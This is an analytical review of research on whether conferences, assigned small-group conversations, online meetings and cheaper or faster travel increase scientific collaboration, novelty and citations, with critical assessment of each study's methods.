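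Lane and colleagues also measured similarity by the number of subject keywords that two people's earlier papers shared. Talking seemed to help people in the middle third of this scale learn from each other. The share of their later keywords that came from the other person's earlier work rose from about 4% to almost 8%, or some six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one paper carries. This result draws on a third of all pairs rather than a dozen people. But keyword similarity made no clear difference to joint papers, and similarity in clinical area made no clear difference to learning. For each of their four sets of predictions, only one of the two measures of similarity supported the prediction. The idea that moderate similarity is best is a reasonable hypothesis for another experiment, but this one provides only weak support for it.

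### Two good talks at the same hour

Teplitskiy and colleagues studied a smaller outcome, citations, with far more data. The data came from Confer, an app that let people mark the conference papers they liked and then built them a schedule of the talks. The study covers 2,481 users and almost 84,000 likes at 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020. Two large annual conferences on how people use computers supplied most of the data.

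The natural experiment comes from the timetable. A user who liked two papers scheduled for the same quarter of an hour could see only one of the talks, but she could read both papers online. Someone else who liked one of those papers might have had no clash. The researchers estimated this equation:

chance of citing = b × 1 / (1 + number of clashes) + paper baseline + user baseline + error

Here b is the effect of being able to see the talk. A talk with no clash counts as a full opportunity, a talk with one clash counts as half, and so on. The paper baseline adjusts for some papers attracting more citations or having better slots, and the user baseline adjusts for some people citing more. This leaves the difference between people with and without a clash for the same paper.

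The chance that a user cited a liked paper within two years was 2.4% without the talk and 3.9% with it, a rise of 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 2.1). The 2.4% is an extrapolation to a user with too many clashes to have any chance of attending. In practice, about half of the liked talks had no clash, and a single clash would only halve the effect.

These conferences presented finished papers, so the gain cannot come from comments that helped authors improve their work. Such comments seemed to account for much of the benefit at the political science meeting. Here the gain must come from the audience paying more attention to work they had already found.

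Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured how the same clashes affected papers that a user had not liked but that shared a session with one she had. Being able to attend raised the chance of citing such a paper from 0.4% to 0.9%. The effect per paper is only a third as large as for liked papers, but there were more of these papers. Liked papers account for about 935 expected citations and the others for about 410, or 30.5% of the total effect.

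That percentage is imprecise. It ranges from about a fifth to nearly two-fifths when the estimate for unsought talks varies within its margin of error. Users may also have known about some of the unsought papers but never marked them. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everything people heard in corridors or in sessions where they had liked nothing.

The main threat to the study is that users partly choose their clashes. A user determined to see one talk may remove the others from her timetable, so that the talks without clashes are the ones she cares about most. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked this by adjusting for how close each paper was to the user's own research and whether she shared an institution with its authors, and the estimates did not change. They also dropped every case without a clash, and the effect rose from 1.5 to 4.3 points for liked papers and from 0.5 to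 1.8 for the others. If users removing talks had produced the effect, it should have disappeared.

The researchers took this as support, and it does count against that bias. Still, if the equation were right, the estimate should have stayed about the same. They suggest it changed because the remaining users were younger and learned more from talks. A different bias could also have affected the estimate. Someone who marks four talks at the same hour may be less interested in each of them than someone who marks two, and would cite them less even if she could see them all. There is good evidence that seeing talks increases citations, but not for the exact figure of 1.5 points.

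The benefit depended heavily on how close the paper was to the user's own work, which the researchers measured by comparing titles and abstracts.

| Distance from the user's own work | Effect for liked papers (points) | Effect for unsought papers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Third quarter | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Most distant quarter | 1.0 | −0.1 |

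None of the figures for the two most distant quarters is clearly different from zero. People may have skipped the distant talks, or heard them and found nothing to use. To find out which, Teplitskiy and colleagues compared unsought papers in sessions whose liked papers were equally close to the user, so that users had similar reasons to attend. The distant papers still gained much less, which suggests that exposure alone was not enough. This check had to leave out the baselines for papers and users, so it is weaker than the main analysis.

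### Whom to bring together

These studies seem to disagree about who gains most from meeting. Talks had the most effect on people who already did similar work, and the rise in joint grant applications came entirely from pairs in the same clinical area. When the political science meeting was cancelled, people also lost more collaborations within their own theme than outside it. But the follow-up at Harvard suggests that people from the same area gain less, or even lose, by meeting.

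Part of the disagreement is over what "similar" means. A clinical area is a broad category. Neurology and oncology each accounted for a quarter of the Harvard participants, and two oncologists may have little in common beyond the kind of patients they treat. Comparing abstracts, as in computer science, is a much finer measure, and two people in the same clinical area could easily be far apart on it. The outcomes also differ. A citation requires only that a paper be relevant, while a joint project also requires each person to contribute something the other lacks.

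Two people can do similar work and still be unlikely to meet on their own. Catalini (2017), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal limited the university's choice of where to put them. Being located together made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to do joint research, and most of the effect came from pairs that had previously faced more difficulty finding each other. Sharing a building creates much more contact than an evening of posters, so an organiser can infer little from the size of this effect, but the pattern suggests favouring people who would otherwise struggle to find each other.

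The best guess from these studies is that organizers should invite people who work on closely related problems but rarely meet, for example because they belong to different institutions. There is fairly good evidence for choosing people with related problems, but less for choosing people who rarely meet, because the Harvard experiment could not detect whether pairs from different hospitals gained more or less than pairs from the same hospital.

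These studies offer little support for events meant to bridge disciplines. Harvard Catalyst wanted to connect imaging specialists with clinicians, but there was no sign that sharing a room helped these mixed pairs more than others. Organisers who want links across fields should probably choose people who already share a specific problem and give them more than 90 minutes. Counts of applications and citations cannot show that such events are a waste, because they would miss a single encounter between researchers from different disciplines that changed a field.

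There is also no good case for keeping close competitors apart. The clearest drawback of bringing them together at Harvard was that they cited each other a little less, perhaps only because they had stopped doing the same work.

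## Research meetings and teams that moved online

The pandemic led Scialog to hold live online meetings, which can be compared with its in-person ones. Harvard's poster evenings and the computer science conferences had no live online version. Scialog is a series of meetings that the Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a US non-profit funder, has held since 2010. Each three-day meeting brings together about 50 early-career scientists and about ten senior scientists, who lead discussions. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals for seed money. RCSA usually receives 20 to 35 proposals and funds five to eight.

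### Assigned conversations

RCSA decides who talks to whom for much of the meeting. Everyone attends some discussions in groups of about ten and others in groups of three or four, and a survey beforehand records how well each person knows the others. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) used these records from four in-person meetings between 2015 and 2018 to examine whether assigned conversations led to joint proposals.

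They first needed a measure of contact. If N people share a session lasting T minutes and all speak equally, each of them listens to any one of the others for T/N minutes. Doubling this, so that a conversation between two people counts in full, gives:

effective time = 2T / N

Half an hour in a group of four counts as 15 minutes of effective time together, and 75 minutes in a group of twelve counts as 12.5 minutes. Pairs who applied together had spent 63% more effective time together than pairs who did not.

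Conversation may not have caused that difference, because RCSA did not assign the groups at random. It used a program that searched for timetables that mixed disciplines, methods and genders and separated people who already knew each other. But many timetables scored about equally well, and RCSA chose among them on other grounds. For one meeting, Zajdela and colleagues combined the 50 best alternatives for the larger groups with the 50 best for the small groups, which gave 2,500 timetables that RCSA could have used.

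They then calculated how much contact the pairs who had applied together would have had under each alternative timetable. If conversation made no difference, about half the alternatives should have given these pairs more contact than the real timetable did. Instead, the real timetable gave them more contact than over 99% of the alternatives. The only exceptions had the same small groups as the real timetable and differed only in the larger ones.

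Among 984 pairs who had not known each other, 15% of those who shared a small session applied together (95% confidence interval 10% to 21%). The rate was 1.7% (0.85% to 2.8%) among pairs who did not share one but would have under at least one alternative timetable. Leaving out pairs who could never have met makes the comparison fairer, because the program may have kept them apart for reasons that also made them unlikely partners.

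The figure of 2,500 overstates the strength of the evidence. Those timetables contain only 50 sets of small groups, and the small groups account for nearly all of the result. The result is therefore more like coming first out of 50, which would happen by chance about one time in 50. RCSA might also have chosen its timetable partly on a hunch about who would work well together, but it is hard to see how that could produce a ninefold difference.

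A rise of 13 percentage points is about a hundred times that from sharing a room at Harvard. Much of the difference probably comes from the setting. Scialog participants talked in groups of three or four instead of walking past posters, had to find partners within days, and knew that RCSA would fund roughly one proposal in four.

Participants had also come intending to apply with somebody. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) reports that, at the same four meetings, those who joined any team joined only 1.3 to 1.6 teams on average. A partner from someone's small group must therefore often have taken the place of a partner from elsewhere at the meeting. The timetable test is good evidence that organisers can influence who works with whom, but it cannot show that small groups increase the number of teams.

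### How much conversation, and with how many people

Zajdela and colleagues also proposed a model of how teams form. In its simplest version, the chance P that two people will team up rises while they are talking and falls while they are not:

rate of change of P = S × i × (1 − P) − W × (1 − i) × P

Here i is the intensity of their contact, from 0 for none to 1 for a private conversation. S is how quickly talking builds interest, and W is how quickly interest fades. In this version everyone eventually forgets everyone else, so the final version adds a threshold. Pairs who pass it keep a higher chance of teaming up even after they stop talking, and the rest drift back to a low chance.

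The version of the model with a threshold fitted the data better than seven alternatives at all four meetings. Its advantage was small at an astronomy meeting where many participants already knew each other and acquaintance alone predicted the teams almost as well. If there is a threshold, one long conversation in a small group should do more to help form a team than several brief contacts in large groups. But Zajdela and colleagues fitted the model separately to each meeting, and predicting the teams at a new meeting would be a better test.

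Zajdela and Landry looked at teams of three. Of the 113,908 possible trios at the four meetings, 52 applied together. In their model, half an hour together in a group of three multiplied a trio's odds of applying by 22. The same amount of contact multiplied the odds by about 13 if each of the three pairs had it separately, and by 2.4 if only one pair had it. The chance of applying together was still small, at about 1 in 900 for a trio with half an hour together, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for a trio with no assigned contact.

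The difference between 22 and 13 is within the margin of error. But talking as a trio takes less time, because each person attends one session instead of two. Zajdela and Landry do not claim that these results are causal, because they did not repeat the test with alternative timetables.

### The same kind of meeting by video

Scialog moved online in autumn 2020 and returned to in-person meetings in spring 2022. RCSA's *The Science of Scialog* (2022) reports eight online meetings. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by Zajdela, the mathematician Daniel Abrams and three co-authors from RCSA, compares five online meetings with four in-person ones. The nine meetings had 573 participants and more than 12,000 possible pairs.

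| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Four, before the pandemic | Five, during the pandemic |
| Length | Three days | Two days |
| Time to write proposals | During the meeting | A week afterwards |
| Participants who submitted a proposal | 88% | 80% |

Assigned conversation led to joint proposals in both formats. The paper reports a significantly larger effect online, although Zajdela described the effects as similar in an interview with RCSA (2025). An earlier analysis in Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022) also found a stronger relationship online. Pairs who teamed up had interacted about 1.6 times as much as other pairs at in-person meetings, and about twice as much at online ones.

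Assigned conversations could have a larger effect online even if video meetings produced fewer pairs. For example, ten pairs might form at an in-person meeting, five after an assigned conversation and five over dinner, while eight form online, seven of them after an assigned conversation. The assigned groups would then predict the online pairs much more accurately. This fits the researchers' finding that informal contact played a larger part in person. In an interview for Advanced Science News' *Computer model determines how conferences can be primed for collaboration* (2022), Zajdela suggested that a meeting without coffee breaks might produce more varied teams, because people tend to drift towards others like themselves during the breaks.

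The share of participants who submitted a proposal is a better guide to the total effect. The eight-point gap is modest, and with only nine meetings, some of it could be chance. But online participants had an extra week to write, which may have hidden a larger gap.

Zajdela said online meetings were about half as effective as in-person meetings at building a community. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) explains that people who met in person got to know a larger share of the other participants. A joint proposal is only one possible benefit of a meeting. Someone who gets to know 30 people in neighbouring fields can also ask one of them for help three years later.

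The online meetings were also a third shorter, lasting two days instead of three. If people get to know each other at a steady rate, the shorter length alone would reduce new acquaintances to 67% of the in-person level, and only the further drop to 50% would be due to video. But RCSA shortened the meetings because people tire of video calls, so the lost day is partly due to the format too. RCSA also tried a "happy hour" on Gather, a platform where people move around a virtual room, with mixed success. After a day on Zoom, participants were tired and had other things to do.

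The effects of the pandemic are harder to separate from those of the format, because every in-person meeting took place before it and every online meeting during it. Isolation and worry may have made people less sociable, which would make online meetings look worse than they would now. Novelty and a lack of alternatives could have made them look better. The meetings also covered different scientific topics, which were not randomly assigned to formats.

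Zajdela, Abrams and their co-authors checked their results on the March Meeting of the American Physical Society, which draws around 10,000 people. They used the publication records of more than 250,000 pairs of people who had spoken in sessions at three of these conferences. Again, online and in-person meetings had similar effects on collaboration. RCSA also reports that its small meetings were much more effective at starting new collaborations than the large physics meetings. That comparison is doubtful, since a proposal in a competition for teams takes much less work than a joint paper. Physicists who speak in the same session also tend to work on the same subject, so they might have written together anyway.

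RCSA has returned to meeting in person and decided against fully hybrid meetings because it doubts that it could keep in-person and remote participants on an equal footing. Participants still learn their small groups in advance and look each other up, a habit kept from the pandemic that makes it easier to find out whether a stranger is worth talking to.

### Who comes when nobody has to travel

Scialog invites a fixed number of people, so its results leave out the main advantage of online meetings, which is that more people can attend. In 2020, the International Conference on Learning Representations (a machine-learning conference), the American Astronomical Society and the North American Membrane Society moved meetings online. Attendance was roughly 40% to 120% higher than in earlier years. The number of women attending rose by 60% to 260%, and their share of the audience also grew.

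Cost is a large part of the explanation. Attending one of these conferences in person had cost a scientist from Africa between 80% and 250% of their country's annual GDP per head, compared with about 3% for a scientist from the United States. In a survey by the membrane society, about a third of respondents had not planned to attend the in-person meeting. Of those, 47% gave convenience as their main reason for joining online and 34% gave cost.

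Moving a meeting online can reduce attendance from some regions. The membrane society held its talks live at times that suited North America. Attendance from Europe doubled, but attendance from Asia, where the talks ran around midnight, fell by 62%. The machine-learning conference recorded most of its talks in advance, and attendance rose in every region.

Registering for an online conference requires much less commitment than flying to one, so these figures overstate the gain in participation. About 96% of the membrane society members surveyed preferred to network in person, although 43% preferred to watch the talks online.

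The larger audience online might offset the weaker contact. If each online attendee gained half as much as someone attending in person, as in Scialog's result on community, an audience 40% larger would produce 70% of the in-person total benefit, and one 120% larger would produce 110%. Half is a guess for conferences this big, but this rough calculation suggests that an online meeting can come close to the in-person total. Some of the benefit would shift from people who could have travelled to people who otherwise could not have attended.

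Most organisers soon went back to meeting in person. *Reverse adoption of information and communication technology among organisers of academic conferences* examined 547 calls for papers for conferences between August 2022 and July 2023. Two-thirds of the conferences were in person, a fifth were hybrid and 13% were online. Environmental scientists have a particular reason to fly less, and *The reversion to in-person conferences in the environmental sciences* (2025) argues that their societies should move training and public outreach online. It also suggests conferences with several hubs linked by video, so that people can travel to a nearby one.

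In 2024, a microbial ecology conference let people attend at local hubs or from home. According to *MEEhubs2024*, people who joined from home reported fewer scientific discussions and less recognition than those at the hubs, and some felt like second-class participants. People at the hubs enjoyed the company, but some already knew many of the others there. Local hubs save travel by gathering people who live near each other, but these people are also the most likely to have met already. When a storm cancelled a political science meeting, the clearest losses were in collaborations between institutions, which a local hub would do less to create than a full meeting.

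### What physicists missed

Collaborations may also be a poor measure of what scientists get from meeting. In *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes (2023) distinguish two views of scientific communication. In the first view, scientists exchange information, and a good video link can carry most of it. In the second, they learn a culture by spending time together, much as people become fluent in a language. That culture includes which results their colleagues quietly doubt and whose measurements to trust.

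Collins and colleagues surveyed physicists who study gravitational waves and specialists in photonics, the science of controlling light. The first questionnaire went out in April 2020, and 56 of the respondents answered a second in November. Before the pandemic, these scientists each went to about five conferences a year and reported forming roughly one and a quarter useful new relationships a year there. At that rate, the 56 would have formed about 35 in six months, but they reported six. Among the gravitational-wave physicists, 34 out of 35 had formed none.

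The two figures behind this striking drop are only loosely comparable. In April, respondents recalled encounters that had turned out to be useful. In November, they were asked about lasting or working relationships that had begun in the past six months, and some said it was too early to tell. Lockdown had also closed laboratories, stopped visits and occupied parents with childcare, which would have reduced new relationships even if every conference had gone ahead. Many respondents were describing ordinary video calls, so their answers do not show what a carefully designed online meeting could achieve.

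The questionnaires are more useful for showing what a count of joint papers would miss. One engineer described presenting measurements of a semiconductor just after a speaker whose results contradicted them. They argued for two days, went home to check their experiments, and agreed within a couple of months. The engineer thought the dispute could otherwise have continued in journals for years. Another respondent, a materials engineer, recalled several researchers at a conference confiding that they doubted certain published results. The engineer thought people would be much less likely to say so as openly in an email, which leaves a record.

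About a third of the November answers mentioned harm to newcomers, although nobody had asked about them. Most respondents were pleasantly surprised by how well video worked. Collins and colleagues suggest that both findings arise because established scientists can rely on relationships they formed before the pandemic, while a new doctoral student has none. If so, a field could go without meeting for several years before the damage appeared in its publications. This is plausible, but the delay makes the theory hard to test, because an absence of harm in the first few years would not count for or against it.

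An experiment on trust suggests that the video link itself may not be the problem. In *At Home or at the Office*, participants did structured group tasks either face to face or by video and then rated one another. They liked and trusted each other about as much in both formats. Other experiments conflict, and *A dataset on the experimental study of online and offline communication* describes the findings in this area as fragmented. Still, the result fits what happened at Scialog. Video seems to work fairly well when an organiser puts people into a small group and gives them a task, but online meetings lack unplanned contact.

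### Ideas over video

Video might affect creativity as well as trust. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav (2022) randomly assigned 602 people to work in pairs, either in the same room or by video from separate rooms. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a product such as a frisbee, then a minute to choose their best idea. Pairs on video averaged about 15 ideas, compared with about 17 for pairs in the same room. Video pairs also had fewer creative ideas, but were no worse at choosing their best one.

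Brucks and Levav found the same reduction in ideas among 1,490 engineers in five countries, who worked in pairs on ideas for new products for their company. This makes the result less likely to depend on the frisbee task. People on video looked more at their partner's face on the screen and less at the room around them, and remembered less of what was in the room. Brucks and Levav argue that this narrow visual focus also narrows people's thinking, which would explain why they had fewer ideas.

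Random assignment makes this better evidence on the effect of video than anything from the pandemic, but the experiment covers much less than a conference does. It gave everyone a partner, so it didn't test how people find one, and a drop from 17 ideas to 15 in five minutes may not matter to a project that lasts two years. The difference between the two tasks is the most useful result for an organiser. It suggests that a workshop meant to produce new research ideas has more reason to meet in person than a panel choosing among finished proposals.

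### Teams that are always apart

Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) studied a much larger outcome in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*. They analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century, and compared teams whose members worked in the same city with teams spread over several cities. Their measure of a breakthrough, the disruption score, depends on what later papers cite:

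disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the work, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A high score suggests that the work replaced earlier research, and a low score that it built on that research.

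Lin, Frey and Wu found that dispersed teams were less likely to produce disruptive work in every field and period, and at every team size. They also found that members in different cities tended to share technical tasks late in a project and were less likely to conceive the idea and design the research together.

The study compares dispersed teams with people who can see each other every day, so it does not test whether conferences help. A team spread over three cities works apart for most of the year, even if its members meet at a conference in the summer. Organisers need a comparison between dispersed teams that meet occasionally and those that never meet, which the study does not provide.

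Conferences also create dispersed teams. If collaborations across cities really are less original, a conference that leads people to write papers with someone far away instead of a nearby colleague could reduce the number of breakthroughs. There is no such loss if the distant collaboration is in addition to local ones.

Selection could also explain part of the gap. Researchers often look for distant partners because a project needs a particular dataset, instrument or technique, and such projects may be less likely to overturn earlier work wherever the team members are based. The score is also flawed because a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the score regardless of the paper's content. The finding on how teams divide tasks is more useful for planning a meeting. If dispersed teams mostly miss out on working together at the start, they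 should meet when they are choosing the question and designing the study, rather than when they are writing up.

### Fewer citations after 2020

Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, tried to measure how the move to remote work changed research as a whole. They analysed 1.6 million preprints (papers posted online without waiting for a journal) from 2000 to 2023, about half of them in physics and most of the rest in computer science and mathematics. From 2021, a growing share of collaborations crossed institutions, and the average distance between co-authors rose more steeply than before. Meanwhile, first-year citations to preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 began to fall after two decades of growth.

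Venturini and colleagues suggest that remote tools widened scientists' networks while the loss of spontaneous meetings lowered the quality of their work. Both trends may be real but have other causes. The pandemic affected everyone, so there is no unaffected group to use in a difference-in-differences comparison, and anything else that changed after 2020 could have produced the same pattern.

The growth in the number of papers is one possible explanation for the fall in average citations. The dataset contains about 96,000 preprints a year for 2015 to 2019 and about 147,000 a year for 2021 to 2023. If the additional papers were less notable than the rest, the average would fall even if no existing research group did worse work. The average also covers all fields, and some cite new papers faster than others, so a change in the mix of fields would affect it too.

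The most recent citation counts may also be incomplete. Venturini and colleagues used a December 2024 copy of a citation database. By then, a preprint from late 2023 had barely had the full year over which citations were counted, and databases take time to add the newest citing papers. The researchers found a similar decline when they counted citations over two years, but preprints from 2023 had not yet had two years to be cited. Incomplete counts could make the later part of the decline look steeper, but they cannot easily explain a decline that began in 2021.

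The increase in distant collaboration may also have other causes. When a researcher changes jobs and keeps writing with her old colleagues, their work appears in the data as a new link between institutions, even though they already knew each other. The effect of distance was also changing before the pandemic. In a model that Venturini and colleagues fitted to each month's papers, distance became a greater obstacle to collaboration from about 2018 until 2021, and then a smaller one.

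The turning point in 2021 is hard to interpret because research takes time. A paper from 2021 may come from a team that formed on Zoom in 2020, so remote tools could have caused the rise. But papers from 2022 and 2023 appeared when travel was resuming, and some may come from people who had just met in person again. Cancelled conferences could instead have held back distant collaboration until 2021, and the return of travel could have revived it. Comparing fields that returned to in-person conferences at different times would help separate these explanations.

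## Cheaper flights and faster trains between researchers

The cost of travel sometimes changes between some places but not others, so researchers have an unaffected group for comparison, which studies of the pandemic lack. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) studied Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier that opened routes across the United States at different dates. They compared how many papers chemists at either end of a route wrote together before and after the cheap flights began.

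### New routes and pairs of chemists

Catalini and colleagues started with directories of more than 20,000 chemistry faculty and matched each university to every airport within 50 miles. They found 8,311 pairs in different departments who had coauthored a paper. Southwest connected 1,158 of these pairs between 1993 and 2012. The researchers excluded pairs less than 200 miles apart, pairs in which someone changed university around the time the route opened, and pairs whose route Southwest dropped within two years. They followed the remaining 758 pairs for an average of 17 years.

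Southwest's arrival cut fares by 17% to 19% and raised passenger numbers by more than half. Flights became hardly any more direct, so the change was in price, not travel time.

All 758 pairs eventually got a cheap route, so the comparison relies on differences in timing. The researchers estimated this equation:

expected joint papers in a year = exp(pair baseline + year baseline + b × S)

S is 1 once Southwest has arrived and 0 before. The pair baseline adjusts for anything permanent about the two people, and the year baseline for the general growth in co-authorship. The estimate of b is 0.505. Since e^0.505 is about 1.66, joint papers rose by about 66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 110%. (NBER's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 50%, which treats b itself as the percentage.)

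The absolute gain was small, because an average pair wrote only about 0.11 joint papers a year. The researchers roughly estimate that the cheap routes led to about 375 extra papers over ten years, or half a paper per pair. This estimate covers only people who wrote together at some point, and two chemists picked at random would gain almost nothing.

### Did Southwest choose places that were growing anyway?

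Airlines open routes where they expect demand. If the cities they connected were booming, their universities may have been expanding too, and their chemists might have written more papers with colleagues everywhere.

Catalini and colleagues found no clear rise in collaboration in the year before a route opened, then a jump of about 62% in the year it opened. The gradual growth of a city is hard to square with this pattern, because it should have raised collaboration before the flights began. The jump is also fast for research, even in chemistry, where journals typically publish within three to ten months of submission. Many of the first extra papers probably came from projects already under way, which cheap flights helped people finish.

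Adjusting for the scientists' ages and their departments' research spending barely changed the result. The researchers also looked at 171 pairs on routes that Southwest soon abandoned. The airline had presumably considered those cities promising too, yet collaboration did not rise. This test is weak because the interval runs from a fall of 36% to a rise of 48%, and Southwest may have left because those cities were growing more slowly.

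The pattern across routes is more convincing, because city growth would not easily produce it. The effect was larger where Southwest was the first low-cost airline, and was not clearly different from zero where another low-cost airline already flew. There was also no effect in the Northeast corridor, where people could take the train.

In the paper's data, the chemists' joint papers with colleagues in the same city also rose by about 10% after Southwest arrived. Cheap flights do not directly help such collaborations, so the rise suggests that the chemists became busier for other reasons. If the same forces raised papers with distant colleagues by 10%, the flights would account for a rise of about 51% instead of 66%. This adjustment is rough, since the flights could also have affected local work indirectly, for example by drawing people away from local partners.

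Catalini and colleagues also analysed nearly a million papers by authors in different urban areas, this time allowing each area its own growth trend. Collaboration rose by about 17% in chemistry, 15% in physics, 27% in engineering and 64% in biology. These papers include work by people outside the original sample of faculty, so the figures need not match those for the 758 pairs. But 66% now seems too high as a general guide. Cheaper flights probably do increase collaboration, but the size of the increase varies a lot between fields.

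### Who gained

A researcher can work with a local colleague at little cost or pay to travel to someone who suits the project better. Catalini and colleagues therefore expected cheaper travel to bring the largest gains to scientists with few suitable partners nearby. To test this, they compared each scientist's output with that of others in the same department.

The table converts the published estimates into percentages, and the confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

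| Pairs | Change in joint papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists, both more productive than their colleagues | +137% | +39% to +304% |
| Chemists, one more productive | +76% | +31% to +138% |
| Chemists, neither more productive | +26% | −29% to +123% |
| Chemists in different subfields | +95% | +41% to +170% |
| Chemists in the same subfield | +40% | +2% to +94% |
| Mathematicians | +28% | +1% to +63% |

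The order fits the theory, but the intervals overlap so much that the differences between groups of chemists could be due to chance. The paper reports that these differences are statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with its standard errors. The effect was also stronger for younger scientists and for pairs who lived further apart.

Mathematicians rarely need equipment, so they offer a test of whether cheap flights helped chemists only by giving them access to each other's equipment. The 431 pairs of mathematicians in this sample also wrote more together, but their local papers rose by about 22%, nearly as much as their distant ones. After the same adjustment as before, a rise of only about 5% could be attributed to the flights. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different numbers of pairs, but the result for mathematicians is much less secure than the one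 for chemists.

Some distant work replaced local work. When both members of a pair were more productive than their colleagues, they wrote about half as many papers with less productive people in their own departments. But less productive scientists wrote more with each other, and local collaboration as a whole did not fall. This result is more encouraging than that of the hurricane study, in which new partners from outside the conference seemed to replace most of the lost ones. However, Catalini and colleagues did not count each scientist's total papers, so some of the extra work may have replaced projects with partners in other distant cities.

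### Better papers, or only more of them?

In years when a pair published together, their papers drew about 52% more citations after the cheap flights began. This is weak evidence of better work, because the interval runs from a 4% fall to a 141% rise. In the larger regional sample, the number of joint chemistry papers rose by 23% and their total citations by 27%. That implies only about 3% more citations per paper, which gives little support for a rise in average quality.

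The evidence on novelty is somewhat better. Catalini and colleagues counted keywords that had not appeared in earlier papers, and topics that were about to grow quickly in popularity. Both measures rose among the pairs of chemists, though neither increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. In the regional sample, novel work rose by about 44%, roughly twice the increase in the number of papers, but with a wide margin of error. The number of papers that relied on specialised equipment more than doubled among the chemists. This result was statistically clearer, but it comes from only 74 pairs.

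### Investors, trains and long-haul flights

*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, deals more directly with the problem of booming cities. It examines new airline routes that shortened the round trip between venture capital investors and young companies they had already funded by an average of 126 minutes. Because each route affected only some pairs of investors and companies, the researchers could adjust for anything that happened in either city in a given year.

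Companies with a shorter journey to their main investor produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. In a separate survey of 306 investors, almost 90% agreed that they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight. The increases in patents and citations are small compared with the figure for chemists, but they cover all of a company's patents, not only those from joint work with the investor. An investor also has power over a company, which one professor seldom has over another. The study is therefore good evidence that visits can matter after a relationship has begun, but a poor guide to how much they matter for co-authors.

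High-speed trains changed travel time more than price. Dong, Zheng and Kahn (2018), in *The Role of Transportation Speed in Facilitating High Skilled Teamwork*, used about 1.5 million papers to study Chinese cities as they joined the high-speed network. A simple comparison showed about 8% more papers after a city was connected. The researchers worried that the government had chosen cities for reasons related to their growth, so they predicted connections from old railway lines and the location of military bases, which raised the estimate to about 30%.

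A 30% increase in a city's total publications seems large for a faster train to cause. Old railway lines and military bases may also have helped cities grow in other ways, which would bias the estimate. The geographical pattern is more believable. Gains were largest in smaller cities within an hour and a half of a major research centre, and disappeared beyond three hours. Links between two major centres, which already had good connections, made little difference. Some researchers moved to newly connected cities, but collaboration also rose among those who didn't move.

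Many countries had a safety rule requiring airlines to carry a double crew on flights scheduled to last more than 12 hours, or about 6,000 miles. Airlines therefore offered fewer direct flights between cities just beyond that distance than between cities just within it, which created a natural experiment. In *Air travel and research collaboration*, Ploszaj (2025) found that pairs of airports just beyond the limit had between 2.6 and 8 fewer joint papers in 2014 than pairs just within it. The lower estimates, around three, are more credible because they adjust for how much research each area produced. The same adjusted comparison showed no clear gap in 1989, when few aircraft could fly that far economically.

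Airlines cannot change the distance between two cities in response to demand, so this design avoids the main objection to the Southwest study. But a few pairs of large research cities account for a great many papers, and a few such pairs just inside the limit could influence the result.

Citations seem to depend less on travel than joint papers do. Bai, Jin and Zhou (2023), in *Proximity and Knowledge Spillovers*, estimated that new American air routes that cut travel time by 20% raised citations between cities by only 0.5%. Travel may have mattered more when other communication was slow and expensive. According to *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, the arrival of jet aircraft accounted for 30% of the growth in the spread of knowledge, as measured by patent citations, between 1951 and 1966.

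### Visa-free entry to China

Cheaper travel does not help researchers who cannot get a visa. Since 2023, China has let citizens of a growing list of countries enter without one. Cai, Liu and Wang (2025), in *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, compared 15 countries that joined the list between December 2023 and July 2024 with 66 that had not. Joint preprints with authors in China rose by about 14% (95% confidence interval 4% to 25%).

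This is the only one of these studies with data from after the pandemic, when video calls had become routine. But it followed countries for only five to twelve months after visa-free entry began, and a rise was already detectable in the first month. Few people could plan a trip, start a project and post a paper that quickly. The early rise may have come from visits that helped with nearly finished papers, or better diplomatic relations may have led to both visa-free entry and more joint work.

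The increase was clearest in countries that publish less research, at about 27%. Half of the monthly counts are zero or one joint paper, so a few papers can produce a large percentage change. Cai and colleagues did not measure the quality of the papers.

They also found a smaller effect where joint conference papers were more common, and suggested that conferences partly substitute for the visits that visa-free entry allows. That result is significant only at the 10% level, and two people can co-write a conference paper without both attending.

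### Travel grants

Because fares stayed low, two chemists could fly to plan a project, run an experiment in one of their laboratories and meet again to write it up. Suppose the flights led each pair to meet one extra time a year. Half an extra paper per pair over ten years would then be one paper for every 20 extra meetings. But this average would not show whether the first meeting mattered more than the tenth, and a single workshop provides only one meeting.

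Some evidence suggests that return visits matter. Catalini and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both found larger effects among pairs who had written together before the change in travel and did so again afterwards. This comparison is unreliable because it sorts pairs by what they did afterwards, but the study of investors also supports the idea that return visits matter. A funder could keep part of a workshop's travel budget for participants who start a project and want to meet again. None of these studies tested such grants, so it would be worth awarding them at random among suitable applicants and comparing the results.

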